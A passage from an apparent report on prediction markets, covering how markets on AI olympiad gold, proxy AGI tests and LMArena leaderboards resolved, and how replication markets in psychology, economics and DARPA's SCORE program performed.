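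Even these rules didn't say how many attempts an AI could make. One trader assumed it would get a single try at each problem, since human contestants do. A model with a 10% chance of proving something on each try has an 88% chance of proving it at least once in 20 tries, because 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. Another trader replied that a billion tries would be fair for computer-checked proofs, since the checker picks out the correct one and the point is to solve the problem. For proofs in ordinary language, the trader said, nobody would read and grade ten versions. That is a sensible point about the effort of grading, but a company could still make a hundred complete attempts and announce the best.

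The July scores fit these criteria well. Both companies reported within days of the contest and said that their systems had used no tools or internet access and had kept to the time limit. If a trader distrusted OpenAI's own graders, Google's officially graded score was enough for a Yes. The only phrase that could have caused an argument was an aside in which the author explained a gold-medal score as "top ~50 human performance". In 2025, 67 people won gold, and the AI systems had the lowest score that qualified.

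### The public model that did or did not win gold

The public-model market had only 35 traders, and it produced the hardest ruling of the four. Its author, who trades as Lovre, wanted to know whether the public could use an AI model to produce gold-medal solutions once the problems were online. Lovre deliberately defined "publicly accessible" leniently. People had to know about the model, and there had to be credible evidence that somebody outside the laboratory had run it and produced the solutions. Lovre said that outside safety testing of an unreleased OpenAI model would count and that Google's internal AlphaProof system would not. Lovre promised to look for a community consensus in complicated cases.

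OpenAI's and Google's gold-level systems did not count because they were private. Then a paper reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public Google model, had solved five of the six problems with the right prompting. This came close to meeting the literal terms of the market, since people outside the laboratory had used a public model to produce solutions worth 35 points.

Lovre resolved the market to No on July 29, calling the outcome clear, and cited MathArena, a project that tests public models on recent mathematics contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the public models it tested, with 31.55% of the points, or about 13 out of 42, while gold required 35. OpenAI's o3 scored about 7 points and xAI's Grok 4 about 5.

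A trader asked why the paper did not count, and whether people should get a little time to try clever prompts on older models. Lovre answered that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. They also knew the answers by then. Lovre added, half-jokingly, that any model would solve all six problems if someone pasted in the solutions and asked the model to repeat them. People who have seen the solutions can steer a model toward them without meaning to, much as researchers who try many analyses on the same data will eventually find one that gives the result they want.

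The paper's researchers defended it in a reply that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces. They said that their prompts were very general and would work with other models, and that an automatic version was on its way. But they granted that someone without mathematical training would find it hard to get the same score, which is a problem for a claim about what the public can do. The blog post's author did not investigate how much help the model had needed.

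The objection to repeated sampling is weaker than the objection to hints. By one account, MathArena also drew 32 attempts and kept the best, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still fell far short of gold there. The objection to hints also depends on the kind of hint. Google put general tips on how to approach olympiad problems into the instructions for its own gold-level system, and the IMO's president confirmed that score without complaint. Tips that a developer writes before the exam resemble a coach's advice, but Lovre was worried about tips written by someone who had read the solutions, which can give away the answer.

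In an earlier comment on Manifold, Lovre explained that the purpose of "publicly accessible" was to limit how much information about the problems could reach the model. Lovre wondered whether it would have been better to ask if the solutions would be generated in the days right after the exam, an option that had seemed less elegant. A date limit would very likely have excluded the paper without any argument about prompting. The written criteria did not mention hints or attempts, so the ruling rested on Lovre's statement of intent. That reading is reasonable, though Lovre settled on it before looking for the promised consensus.

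Lovre also said what would count as being wrong. If someone found a prompting strategy that took one of the existing models to gold on the 2025 problems, and exactly the same strategy took the same models to gold or close to it in 2026, Lovre would pay every Yes bettor twice what they would have won. This is a good test because nobody can tune a prompt to problems that do not exist yet. The perfect scores of July 2026 do not meet it, because they came from newer systems and the promise was about models from 2025. They leave open whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could have won gold without help.

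Another market's wording seemed more favorable to the same paper. The rules of Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* allowed models that were public before the contest to show equivalent performance after the problems came out. That seems to describe the Gemini paper almost exactly, yet the market's price in August was 6%. Traders evidently expected the market's creator to side with Lovre.

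### What a gold medal measures

A market can resolve correctly and still reveal little about AI if its criteria measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that this was true of the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By bad luck, the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had managed. An AI with the same ability could have missed gold in a different year.

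In some years 28 points are enough for gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Before the contest, Christiano estimated that a system good at geometry, inequalities and a few other mechanical kinds of problem could win gold in 10% to 20% of years. So the outcome of a market on whether an AI will win gold depends partly on which problems the organisers pick.

Christiano had separately given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. To prevent later disputes over which problem was hardest, he defined it as Problem 6, or Problem 3 if certain combinations of topics came up. Problem 6 in 2025 was about combinatorics, so the exception did not apply, and neither company's system solved it. On the same exam, Yudkowsky came out ahead on gold and Christiano on the hardest problem. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* had likewise separated results that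 would make headlines from results that would be news to people who followed the field. It gave a 5% chance to a language model finding a truly creative solution or solving Problem 3 or 6. The systems did solve Problem 3, but it turned out to be unusually easy.

### Stand-in tests for "general" AI

There is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence, so question writers choose substitute tests. Metaculus has two long-running questions on when the first such system will arrive, one with a stricter standard than the other. Each lists tests that a single unified system must pass.

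The weaker version requires a system to converse well enough to win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an old chatbot contest. The system must also score 90% on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, do as well as the top quarter of students on the math section of the SAT, and learn to explore every room of the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. The stronger version requires it to pass a two-hour conversation test with expert judges, assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, average at least 90% on a large collection of exam questions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

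A company could build a system that passes every one of these stand-in tests and still could not do most jobs, since the tests cover only a few skills. The question could also stay open for years after someone builds a system far more capable than its writers had in mind, because nobody sees a reason to run one unified system through an old video game. This second risk grows as the question ages. The Loebner Prize has stopped running, and the SAT threshold looks odd next to systems with perfect olympiad scores.

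Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small market on the risk that a system will satisfy the Metaculus question without being generally intelligent. Traders have put the probability of Yes at 76%. Once the Metaculus question resolves, the market resolves to No if its author feels comfortable calling the winning system generally intelligent, and to Yes if that seems absurd. As a guide, the author would ask whether anything fundamental, beyond scale and resources, keeps the system from running a company, developing new medicines or fighting a war. In a doubtful case, the author may poll a couple of AI safety researchers.

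The Metaculus question has checkable criteria that may miss the idea, while the Manifold question addresses the idea directly but needs a person to judge the answer. When the Manifold market opened, forecasters' dates for the stronger Metaculus question ranged from 2026 to 2047. That range reflects uncertainty about AI and about when someone will attempt the question's model-car task.

### Five pictures

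In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader $100 that within three years image generators would be good at composition, meaning that they would put the right objects in the right relation to each other. To avoid vagueness, he and the reader fixed five prompts in advance, including a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. The best model available would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail. They named a third person to judge if they disagreed.

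Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not generate people, so the prompts used robots instead of humans. Readers disputed whether the pictures matched the prompts. The terms did not cover whether a robot could replace a farmer, and applying "correct in every particular" required a judgment on each detail of each picture. The bet stayed open, and in July 2025 Alexander returned to it with pictures from a newer OpenAI model that he judged correct on all five prompts.

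Two people with a $100 bet could wait until better models made the argument pointless. A prediction market usually can't, because its criteria require the resolver to pay when the event happens. If the first borderline success comes in September 2022, the resolver has to rule on it then, when the capability is only just emerging and the examples are at their most debatable.

People who write resolution criteria cannot foresee every case. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave the example of a contract on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would leave power. The contract also covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", and Alexander wondered whether half an hour in a stuck elevator would count. With thousands of markets resolving each month, he thought it very likely that at least one would depend on a question like this. Most AI questions, though, go wrong in a fairly small number of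 predictable ways.

### What an AI question must fix

The mathematician Terence Tao made many of these points just after the 2025 contest, in remarks that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes at length. He asked readers to imagine a human team whose leader gave the students days instead of hours, rewrote the questions, allowed computers or the internet, let all six students work together, gave hints, submitted only the best of their six answers, or quietly withdrew the team if none was good enough. A team that might not reach bronze under normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these changes. The post accepts this but says it matters mainly for comparing one model with another. It argues that nearly all students would score zero even with most of these advantages, so an AI score of 35 points is remarkable under any of the formats. That is a fair reply about AI progress,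 but a resolver still has to decide whether one result under one set of conditions meets the criteria.

The list below combines Tao's points with the rules Christiano wrote for the bet and the gaps traders found in the other markets.

1. *Which systems count.* The criteria should cover private research models, models that the public can use and models with published code, since these gave three different answers in 2025. They should also cover combinations of several models. A trader on the exam-rules market had to ask, and learned that a combination would count.

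2. *When the system must be ready.* Christiano counted an AI as built before the contest if the software was written, the computers existed and somebody had chosen the exact settings. A company that reported within a week got the benefit of the doubt. The longer it waited after that, the more Christiano would suspect that it had adjusted the system to the problems.

3. *The exact task and its form.* This includes which year's exam counts and who may rewrite the questions. In 2024 Google's staff translated the problems into formal language by hand, as the software developer Simon Willison notes. Christiano would have allowed a translation only if it gave a human contestant no meaningful help, and if the question asked for an answer as well as a proof, the AI had to find the answer itself.

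4. *Time.* Without a limit, a program that listed every theorem derivable from the axioms of mathematics would eventually solve the whole exam, as one trader observed. Google's 2024 system solved one problem in minutes but took up to three days over others. The criteria also need a default for missing figures. If a company solved one of a day's three problems almost instantly and reported two hours for another, Christiano would assume that it had split the time evenly. That leaves 2.25 hours for each of the two harder problems, so the two-hour solution counts. A three-hour solution would not.

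5. *Computing power.* The exam-rules market set no limit, so a company could buy as much thinking as fits into four and a half hours. That is a legitimate choice, but a trader who wants to know what an ordinary user can do needs a different question.

6. *Help from people and tools.* The criteria should deal separately with internet access, software tools, general advice and advice on particular problems, and should say whether anyone may write prompts after seeing the solutions.

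7. *Attempts, and who picks the best one.* Christiano let a system generate many candidate proofs as long as it chose the final one itself. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won. It could split its computers among a hundred approaches and let an automatic rule choose. If a hundred companies each tried once, any success counted, so even Christiano's careful version gave AI as a whole many chances.

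8. *Failed attempts.* Tao declined to comment on any result whose developers had not disclosed their method before the contest. A question can require developers to register an attempt in advance, at the price of excluding some true results.

9. *The threshold, as a number.* "35 points" and "five problems solved completely" are safer than "gold", which moves every year. The criteria should also settle partial credit. Christiano gave none, but did not want to quibble over whether a proof deserved six points or seven.

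10. *Who grades.* Christiano was ready to accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If it did not, he would have resolved to his own probability that a contest jury would have given enough credit for gold. A question that relies on a leaderboard also has to fix which version of it counts and on what day.

11. *What happens if the source falls silent.* A prize can close, and a challenge can go unclaimed because nobody enters it. The criteria should say whether that means No, a void or a longer wait, and whether the named source is the only acceptable evidence or just the preferred one.

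12. *Who rules on what is left.* The criteria should name the resolver, say whether that person may hold a position in the market, and provide for silence or disagreement if there are two of them.

13. *Two deadlines.* One is for the achievement and one for the report of it, each with a time zone. An AI that reaches the threshold in December may not have a published result until February.

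## Markets on whether scientific findings replicate

The olympiad markets ended differently because they had different criteria for what would count. Researchers who set up markets on scientific replication settle that before trading starts. They choose a published finding and decide what a replication, a new test that repeats the study's method, must show. Other researchers then trade for a week or two, a team runs the replication, and the result decides the payout. Psychologists and economists have run markets like these on well over a hundred findings since 2012, and they are the best-controlled evidence on how well traders judge contested claims.

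### From a published finding to a payout

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on replications in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, a large effort to repeat experiments from three leading journals. For each study, a market organiser summarised the hypothesis, and the replication team commented on and approved the summary. A replication succeeded if its result pointed in the same direction as the original with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.

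The traders were psychology researchers, from graduate students to professors, and each received $100 to trade with. They could read the original study and the plan for repeating it. Nobody could trade on a replication they were helping to run. A few researchers running replications knew their results before trading closed, but all of them had agreed not to share results until then. The first 23 markets ran for two weeks in November 2012 with 47 active traders, and another 21 ran in October 2014 with 45.

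With so few people, a buyer might wait days for a seller. The organisers therefore used a program that always offers to trade, following a formula designed by Hanson. If traders have bought s more Yes shares than No shares, the price of Yes is

price = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1)

The organisers set b, which controls how quickly the price moves, to 100. With equal numbers of Yes and No shares the price is 50 cents, and with 100 extra Yes shares it is 73 cents. Spending $10 on Yes at 50 cents would push the price to about 55 cents, and spending the full $100 would push it to 82. The program can lose at most b × ln 2, or about $69, on each market, and the organisers cover this loss as a subsidy to traders who bring information.

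About five months after trading closed, the organisers paid out according to the results. Where a replication was still unfinished, they settled at market prices.

### How often the prices were right

The teams finished 41 of the 44 replications, and 16 of them succeeded. If a price above 50 cents counts as a forecast of success, the prices were right for 29 of the 41, or 71%. Predicting that every replication would fail would have been right 61% of the time, which makes it a harder baseline to beat than a coin flip.

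The average price was 55 cents, but only 39% of the studies replicated. Dreber and colleagues fitted a line to the results and estimated the chance of replication at roughly the price minus 17 points. By that estimate, the difference in price between a study at 70 cents and one at 50 cents about matched the difference in their chances of replicating, but both prices were too high. With 41 studies, the 17-point overpricing could have been due to chance.

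Later projects suggest that they were not. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled these markets with three similar sets. These covered 18 laboratory experiments from two top economics journals, 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, and 24 findings from Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments with large samples.

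*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) added classic findings on social psychology and decision making. The original papers had a median of 1,039 citations, and students at the University of Hong Kong ran the replications. In every project, traders also completed a survey before the markets opened, giving their own probability that each study would replicate.

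| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Prices right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2012 and 2014 | 40 | 38% | 56 cents | 70% | 58% |
| Laboratory economics | 18 | 61% | 75 cents | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 64 cents | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63 cents | 86% | 86% |
| These four pooled | 103 | 49% | 63 cents | 73% | 66% |
| Classic findings | 28 | 57% | 70 cents | 64% | 64% |

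The pooled analysis leaves out one psychology study that had no survey answers, so its figures differ slightly from those of 2015.

Prices were too high on average in all five projects, though only by about a point for the *Nature* and *Science* studies. In economics, traders did no better than someone who predicted success every time. They did much better on the *Nature* and *Science* studies, predicting 18 of 21 outcomes correctly. Twenty-odd studies per project are too few to show whether one field is easier to forecast than another, because results from such small samples are unstable. For the classic findings, for example, the correlation between price and outcome was 0.43 over all 28 studies, but 0.08 for the 12 that traders priced in 2019 and 0.56 for the 16 they priced in 2020.

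Low prices predicted failure much more reliably than high prices predicted replication. In the pooled data, traders priced 31 findings below 50 cents, and only three of those replicated. Of the 72 priced above 50 cents, 25 failed, or about one in three.

### Surveys, p-values and the cost of a market

Surveys are simpler to run than markets, and they did almost as well. In the pooled data, the markets predicted 75 replication results correctly and the surveys 68, a gap that could easily be chance. The markets were clearly ahead on a finer measure, the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the finding replicated and 0 if it didn't. The average was 0.384 for the markets and 0.423 for the surveys.

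Part of that lead came from how Gordon and colleagues combined the survey answers. They averaged people's probabilities, which pulls the result toward 50%, while market prices were more extreme. When they instead rounded each person's answer to Yes or No and counted votes, the survey's error fell to 0.39, almost the same as the market's. Prices and survey averages also matched closely on which studies were doubtful, with a correlation of 0.85.

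The comparison could be biased in either direction because people always filled in the survey before trading. They may have traded better because they had already thought about every study. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that people may also have answered the survey more carefully because they were about to trade, and recommend randomising the order.

Replication can also be predicted without forecasters, from the original p-value alone. Among the 103 pooled findings, 74% of those with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right between 72% and 74% of the time, compared with 73% for the markets. Market prices carried some extra information, since they correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58) than the two p-value groups did (0.46), but much of what traders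 knew was already available in the original papers.

The same thing happened with studies of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the organisers set each market's opening price from the original p-value. Those opening prices classified 76% of the results correctly, compared with 69% for the final prices and 72% for the survey average.

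Forecasters do worse when they have no earlier result to look at. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, ran markets on 22 hypotheses that a team was about to test for the first time with an online game about innovation in groups. The average price was 58 cents, but the data supported only six of the 22 hypotheses. Neither prices nor survey answers had a statistically significant correlation with the results. Only 39 traders took part, and the test used an unfamiliar statistical rule, so the lack of p-values from earlier studies may not fully explain the poor forecasts.

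A market on whether a company's reported AI score will hold up in a second test resembles a replication market, because traders can examine the first result. A market on whether any AI will do a particular task by next year is closer to a market on a new hypothesis, so the good record of replication markets is weak evidence of its accuracy.

### What a successful replication shows

A replication market forecasts the result of a test, and that result can be wrong. The price formula from earlier in this report applies almost unchanged. The chance s that the resolver accepts a true claim becomes the replication's power, its probability of detecting a real effect. The chance f of accepting a false claim becomes the replication's false-positive rate. Dreber and colleagues used the same equation to work back from prices to the probability that each hypothesis was true.

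If a replication has 90% power (s) and a 5% false-positive rate (f), a price of 55 cents means that traders think the hypothesis is about 59% likely to be true, because (0.55 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.59. Researchers can calculate s and f for an experiment of a known size, but nobody can for a panel of judges.

The calculation depends on the assumed size of the effect. The psychology and economics projects used enough participants for 90% power to detect an effect as large as the original study reported. But published effects tend to be too large, because journals prefer striking results. If the real effect is half as big, a standard calculation puts the power at about 37%, and most replications of a true finding will fail. To allow for this, the *Nature* and *Science* project collected data in two stages. If a study failed the first stage, the project added enough participants to give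 the test 90% power to detect half the original effect.

Dreber and colleagues estimated that the typical psychology hypothesis in their sample had a 9% chance of being true before anyone tested it, 56% after the original result was published, and 98% after a successful replication. After a failed replication, the typical figure was 6%, but for one study it was still 80%. The researchers suggested that when traders priced a finding high and it then failed to replicate, the replication itself may have gone wrong, and another would be worth running.

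The statistician Andrew Gelman supported the project but objected to calling hypotheses true or false. One of his examples was the claim that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. He wrote that the effect is surely not exactly zero and will vary between people and places. In his view, it makes sense to ask how large the average effect is, how much it varies, or whether a replication will succeed under a rule fixed in advance, but not how probable it is that the hypothesis is true.

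People tend to reply that traders bet on the replication and not on the truth, which concedes most of his point. It also makes the outcome depend heavily on the rule for deciding whether a finding replicated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) applied thirteen definitions of success to one large set of replications and found success rates from 29% to 75%. A price of 50 cents on "will this replicate?" could therefore be much too high or too low for a reader with a different definition in mind. In the study of classic findings, eight markets had a rule about how many of several results had to hold up, and for some studies the replication team's overall conclusion differed from the market's outcome.

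One of Gelman's readers proposed betting on a number instead, such as how much more slowly people walk. Gelman agreed that this would be better, though he doubted that betting was needed. Another reader warned that such a market would need many more traders.

Forsell and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting replication outcomes*, asked for forecasts of relative effect sizes in Many Labs 2. Viganola and colleagues later had traders forecast effect sizes for their 22 hypotheses, measured in standard deviations. A contract paid between 0 and 100 points for an effect between −1 and +1, so a price of 50 meant no effect. It did not work well. Three of the actual effects fell outside the range that the contracts could express, and the largest was 2.57. The traders' highest forecast was 0.80, for an effect that turned out to be zero. Forecasting a number still makes sense for AI claims, since a success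 rate of 62% tells people more than a verdict that a system "can" do a task, but a small group of traders may not be able to price it.

### Three thousand papers and thirty-seven tests

Nobody will ever try to replicate most published findings, so a market on them would never pay out. In 2019 the US military's research agency, DARPA, started a program called SCORE to rate the credibility of about 3,000 social science papers. One of its teams, Replication Markets, had to find a way to reward traders when only a small fraction of the questions would ever be answered.

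Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, described two solutions. In the first, a market pays only if somebody tests the paper, and payouts are raised to make up for the risk that nobody will. If each paper has a 5% chance of being tested, a winning share pays $20 instead of $1. A trader who thinks a claim is 70% likely to hold up then expects 0.05 × 0.70 × $20, or 70 cents, the same as in an ordinary market. Traders should therefore study every paper, including those they don't expect to see tested, even though bets on 19 papers in 20 will pay nothing.

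The second solution is to score forecasts against a stand-in for the missing result. Suppose the stand-in says Yes for a share s of true claims and for a share f of false ones. Let Y be the score that a forecast would earn if the claim were true, and N the score if it were false. The forecaster receives

[(1 − f)·Y − (1 − s)·N] / (s − f) if the stand-in says Yes

[s·N − f·Y] / (s − f) if it says No

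The errors cancel on average. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a forecaster on a true claim receives (0.9Y − 0.2N) / 0.7 four times in five and (0.8N − 0.1Y) / 0.7 otherwise, which averages to exactly Y. As in the price formula, dividing by s − f makes the scores vary widely when the stand-in is poor.

The organisers estimated the stand-in answers and their error rates from the forecasts themselves, across many questions. That let them award prizes every month instead of waiting a year for results, and participation rose. But if most forecasters share a mistaken belief, the stand-in answers will probably reflect it, and forecasters will score better for agreeing with it.

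The project's invitation, *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), promised over $100,000 in payouts for play-money trading. In the first round, 218 people made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, fewer than six per claim, compared with an average of 57 in the psychology markets of 2012 and 2014.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked the forecasts for 3,000 papers against 37 replications. Replication Markets classified 73% correctly. A rival team, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each paper and then combined their estimates, and it classified 68% correctly. Given one paper that replicated and one that didn't, both methods rated the one that replicated higher about 76% of the time. Structured discussion therefore did about as well as trading, and both did roughly as well as earlier, smaller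 projects, but 37 replications are too few to detect a true difference of several points between the two methods.

A market can also help choose what to test. In a study that the Center for Open Science describes in *Decision markets predict replicability of online experiments*, 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 experiments would replicate. The organisers then repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random. Of the top 12, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom 12. Comparing the extremes makes the market look more accurate than it would on the uncertain cases in the middle. A survey might have chosen much the same experiments, since *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports a correlation of 0.90 between prices and survey answers.

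Liu and colleagues point out that if prices determine which studies are tested, traders could push a price up or down to get a study they expect to profit from tested. In theory, giving every study some chance of selection, and scaling the payouts to match, removes this incentive.

They also proposed using the method in AI research. Traders could bet on whether the published code gives the published result when rerun, and on whether a paper's method works on different data. The third and hardest question is whether the main claim survives a new implementation on new data. Traders would forecast all of them, and testers would check a sample. Conferences could use the prices to decide which submissions needed a closer look. SCORE covered only social and behavioural science, so its 37 tests do not show whether the idea works for AI papers.

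Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, thought 80% to 90% accuracy should be possible. One of his reasons was that the earlier markets were one-off events whose traders got no feedback to learn from.

### Adding trading programs

If a market has too few traders, programs can trade in it too. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026, *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*) trained simple trading programs on the outcomes of 402 earlier replications. The programs used 41 features of a paper, such as its statistics, authors and journal, and bought shares in success or failure depending on which past studies it resembled. In April 2023 the researchers ran markets on 30 studies from six fields, some with programs alone and some with programs and people together. For 15 of the studies they also ran markets with people alone.

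The programs priced all 30 studies between 61 and 76 cents, so they predicted that every study would replicate. Since 17 did, they were right 57% of the time. When people traded alongside the programs, prices moved more, but only 16 predictions were right. For the 15 studies with all three kinds of market, the price was on the correct side of 50 cents nine times when only people traded, eight times when only programs did and seven times when both did.

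The paper's summary is more favourable to the mixed markets because it compares average errors by field. By that measure they beat the programs in four of the six fields, though the difference in psychology was tiny. In psychology, people alone had an average error of 0.38, while both other markets had errors above 0.52, worse than the 0.50 from quoting 50 cents on everything. In SCORE's wider tests, which the Center for Open Science summarised in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), none of three automated methods, including a market of programs, worked consistently either.

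The programs kept the market active and gave it a price at every moment, but that price hardly differed between findings that replicated and findings that did not. The result shows that more trading does not help when the traders have no useful information. It provides little evidence about newer AI systems, because these programs matched papers to past cases by their features and did not reason about the experiments.

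### The LK-99 superconductor

All of these markets had a replication team ready before trading began, but in the summer of 2023 traders bet on a claim that had none. In July, a group in Seoul reported that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Superconductors carry current without resistance, and every known one needs extreme cold or very high pressure, so a real exception would have been a major discovery.

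Manifold and Polymarket soon had markets on the claim, including one on Manifold about whether the result would replicate before 2025. Laboratories around the world tried to make the material from the published recipe, and their early reports conflicted. Prices rose at the beginning of August, when a video from a Chinese laboratory seemed to show a flake of the material partly levitating and theorists in California calculated that its structure had some promising features. Neither the video nor the calculations showed that the material had zero resistance.

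Within about two weeks the claim had collapsed. Several laboratories found no superconductivity in their samples. Others concluded that the sudden drop in resistance the Seoul group had reported came from copper sulfide, an impurity left over from the recipe that changes structure at about the same temperature. Researchers at a Max Planck Institute in Germany grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found they were insulators.

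An explanation of why the first group had seen what it saw convinced people. A failed attempt alone could always mean that the laboratory had made the material badly, and an ordinary success rule in a replication market would not have distinguished that from a false original claim. The Manifold question also needed its deadline, since no number of failures proves that nobody will ever succeed.

LK-99 was an easy case because a sample is cheap to make and anyone with the right equipment can measure it. Forecasters first had to work out which reports to trust, and laboratories settled that for them in public. If the Seoul group had kept the recipe secret, traders might have argued for years. Outsiders often have the same problem with an unreleased AI model, because they can't test it themselves.

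### Whether betting would distort research

The philosopher Michael Thicke worries that markets could do harm even where they forecast well. In climate science, for example, many important predictions concern the second half of the century, while traders prefer bets that pay soon. A bet also needs a question with a definite answer, so "How will rainfall in this region change, and how sure are we?" has to become something like "Will average rainfall at this station exceed that figure by 2035?" If money and attention go to the second kind of question, researchers may turn to it too, and the public may mistake the answer for a verdict on the whole field.

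Replication markets avoid the long wait because the tests end within months. The claims are already in print, and the $50 or $100 that each trader receives is too little to change what psychologists study. Thicke's worry about the wording of questions applies more strongly to these markets. Most of them reduced a finding to one result and one threshold, and the thirteen definitions of success show how much this leaves out. The stand-in tests for "general" AI have the same problem.

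The risk of distortion also grows with the money at stake. When only a few hundred dollars depend on an experiment, a promise of confidentiality is enough to protect the result. Someone who could earn thousands from a failed replication would have a reason to run it carelessly, and carelessness is hard to detect. The first psychology markets barred replicators from trading on their own replications, and a market on a company's AI system would need a similar rule for the people who test it.

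### What a replication market for AI would need

An AI version would begin with a published claim, for example that a model solves 80% of a certain kind of programming problem. An independent team would promise to test the claim, publish the rule for settling the market, and let people trade before running the test. Most of the effort would go into making that promise credible.

The testers need access to the same system the company described. Psychologists can recruit new volunteers without asking the original researchers, but nobody can rerun a private model without its owner's consent. Liu and colleagues noted in 2020 that outsiders could hardly repeat a result like that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because it took so much computing. Public access solves only part of the problem, because companies update their models and the version behind the claim may be gone. The company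 would have to keep that version available, with the same tools and the same limit on computing time.

If the company refuses to allow a test, the market can return everyone's money. The price then reflects how likely the claim is to pass if someone tests it, without doubts about access. But a company will agree more readily when it expects to pass, so prices on the tested claims will run high and won't be a guide to the untested ones. Choosing claims at random from companies that have all agreed to testing in advance would fix this.

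The test must use problems the model has never seen, just as a replication in psychology uses new volunteers. The organisers should write the problems after fixing the model version and keep them secret until the test. They must also decide how many to use. Here a replication has an advantage over a panel, because anybody can calculate s and f for a given number of problems before placing a bet. Suppose the company says its model solves 80% of such problems, a sceptic says 60%, and the pass mark is 70%. With ten problems, the model passes 88% of the time if the company is right (s) and 38% of the time if the sceptic is (f). With 50 problems, the figures are 97% and about 10%. A one-cent change in the price then means that traders' estimate of the probability that the company is right has changed by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with two points in the ten-problem test.

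Someone also has to pay, and testing a claim costs more than running a market on it. In the psychology markets of 2012 and 2014, the traders' money and the program's possible losses came to no more than about $13,000 for 44 studies, while the replications took teams of researchers months of work. For an AI test, too, most of the cost would be in writing new problems, buying computing time and grading long answers. DARPA paid for SCORE because the US Defense Department relies on social science. For AI, the natural funders are governments, insurers and large customers who have to decide whether to trust a system. The company that made the claim could contribute too, as long as it has no say over the problems, the graders or the pass mark.

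If there is money for only a few tests, markets can cover many claims and pay out only on a random sample that gets tested, as Liu and colleagues proposed. The evidence from psychology suggests running a survey first, because it costs less and gives nearly the same answers. A market is worth adding when some people are likely to know things they would not bother to put in a survey. For example, a researcher may have already seen the model fail on similar problems.

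## Benchmark scores and computer-checked proofs as the deciding source

Few prediction markets can pay for their own tests, so many AI markets resolve on a number that somebody else publishes, such as a leaderboard rank or a score on a set of problems. The resolver only has to look up the number on the right day. This prevents most arguments about the ruling, but the number may still be a poor measure of the claim.

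### The "best AI model" contracts

Polymarket regularly lists contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month or a year. The June 2026 contract drew $5 million in trades from 7,380 traders, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket contracts. The resolution source is LMArena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into a score for each model, much as chess federations turn game results into ratings.

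The rules for the end of 2026, also on Struct, leave the resolver almost nothing to decide. The company that owns the highest-ranked text model at noon Eastern time on December 31 wins. If several models share the top rank, the highest score wins, including "any underlying, unrounded, granular values" in the site's data. If the scores are still equal, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins.

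The October 2025 contract ranked companies by score alone and broke ties alphabetically. In the example that Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* reproduces, Google would beat xAI. The newer rule compares hidden decimals first, which makes an alphabetical win much less likely, but a lead in those decimals is far smaller than the margin of error in the votes. When two companies are statistically level, the whole payout still goes to bets on one of them.

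The rules also specify whether to use style control, a setting that estimates how much voters favour long or heavily formatted answers and removes that effect from the scores. The $5 million June contract used the table with style control off. Polymarket ran a matching contract with it on, which drew $1 million, as Struct shows. The two contracts can resolve in favour of different companies at the same time. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* gives the rules of an earlier contract with style control on, which describe "on" as the leaderboard's default. So someone who opened LMArena to see who was winning could have been looking at the table that decided the smaller market.

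In another version, traders bet on which model will lead instead of which company. According to the rules on Struct, Polymarket adds no models after the market opens, and every newcomer counts as "Other". A trader who correctly expects a particular unreleased model to win can only buy "Other", along with everyone who expects a different newcomer.

With rules this exact, the price is almost purely a forecast of the leaderboard. It is a weaker guide to who has the best AI, because companies don't release everything they build and these contracts don't count unreleased models. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI used a model unavailable to the public to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

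### Testing many versions and publishing one

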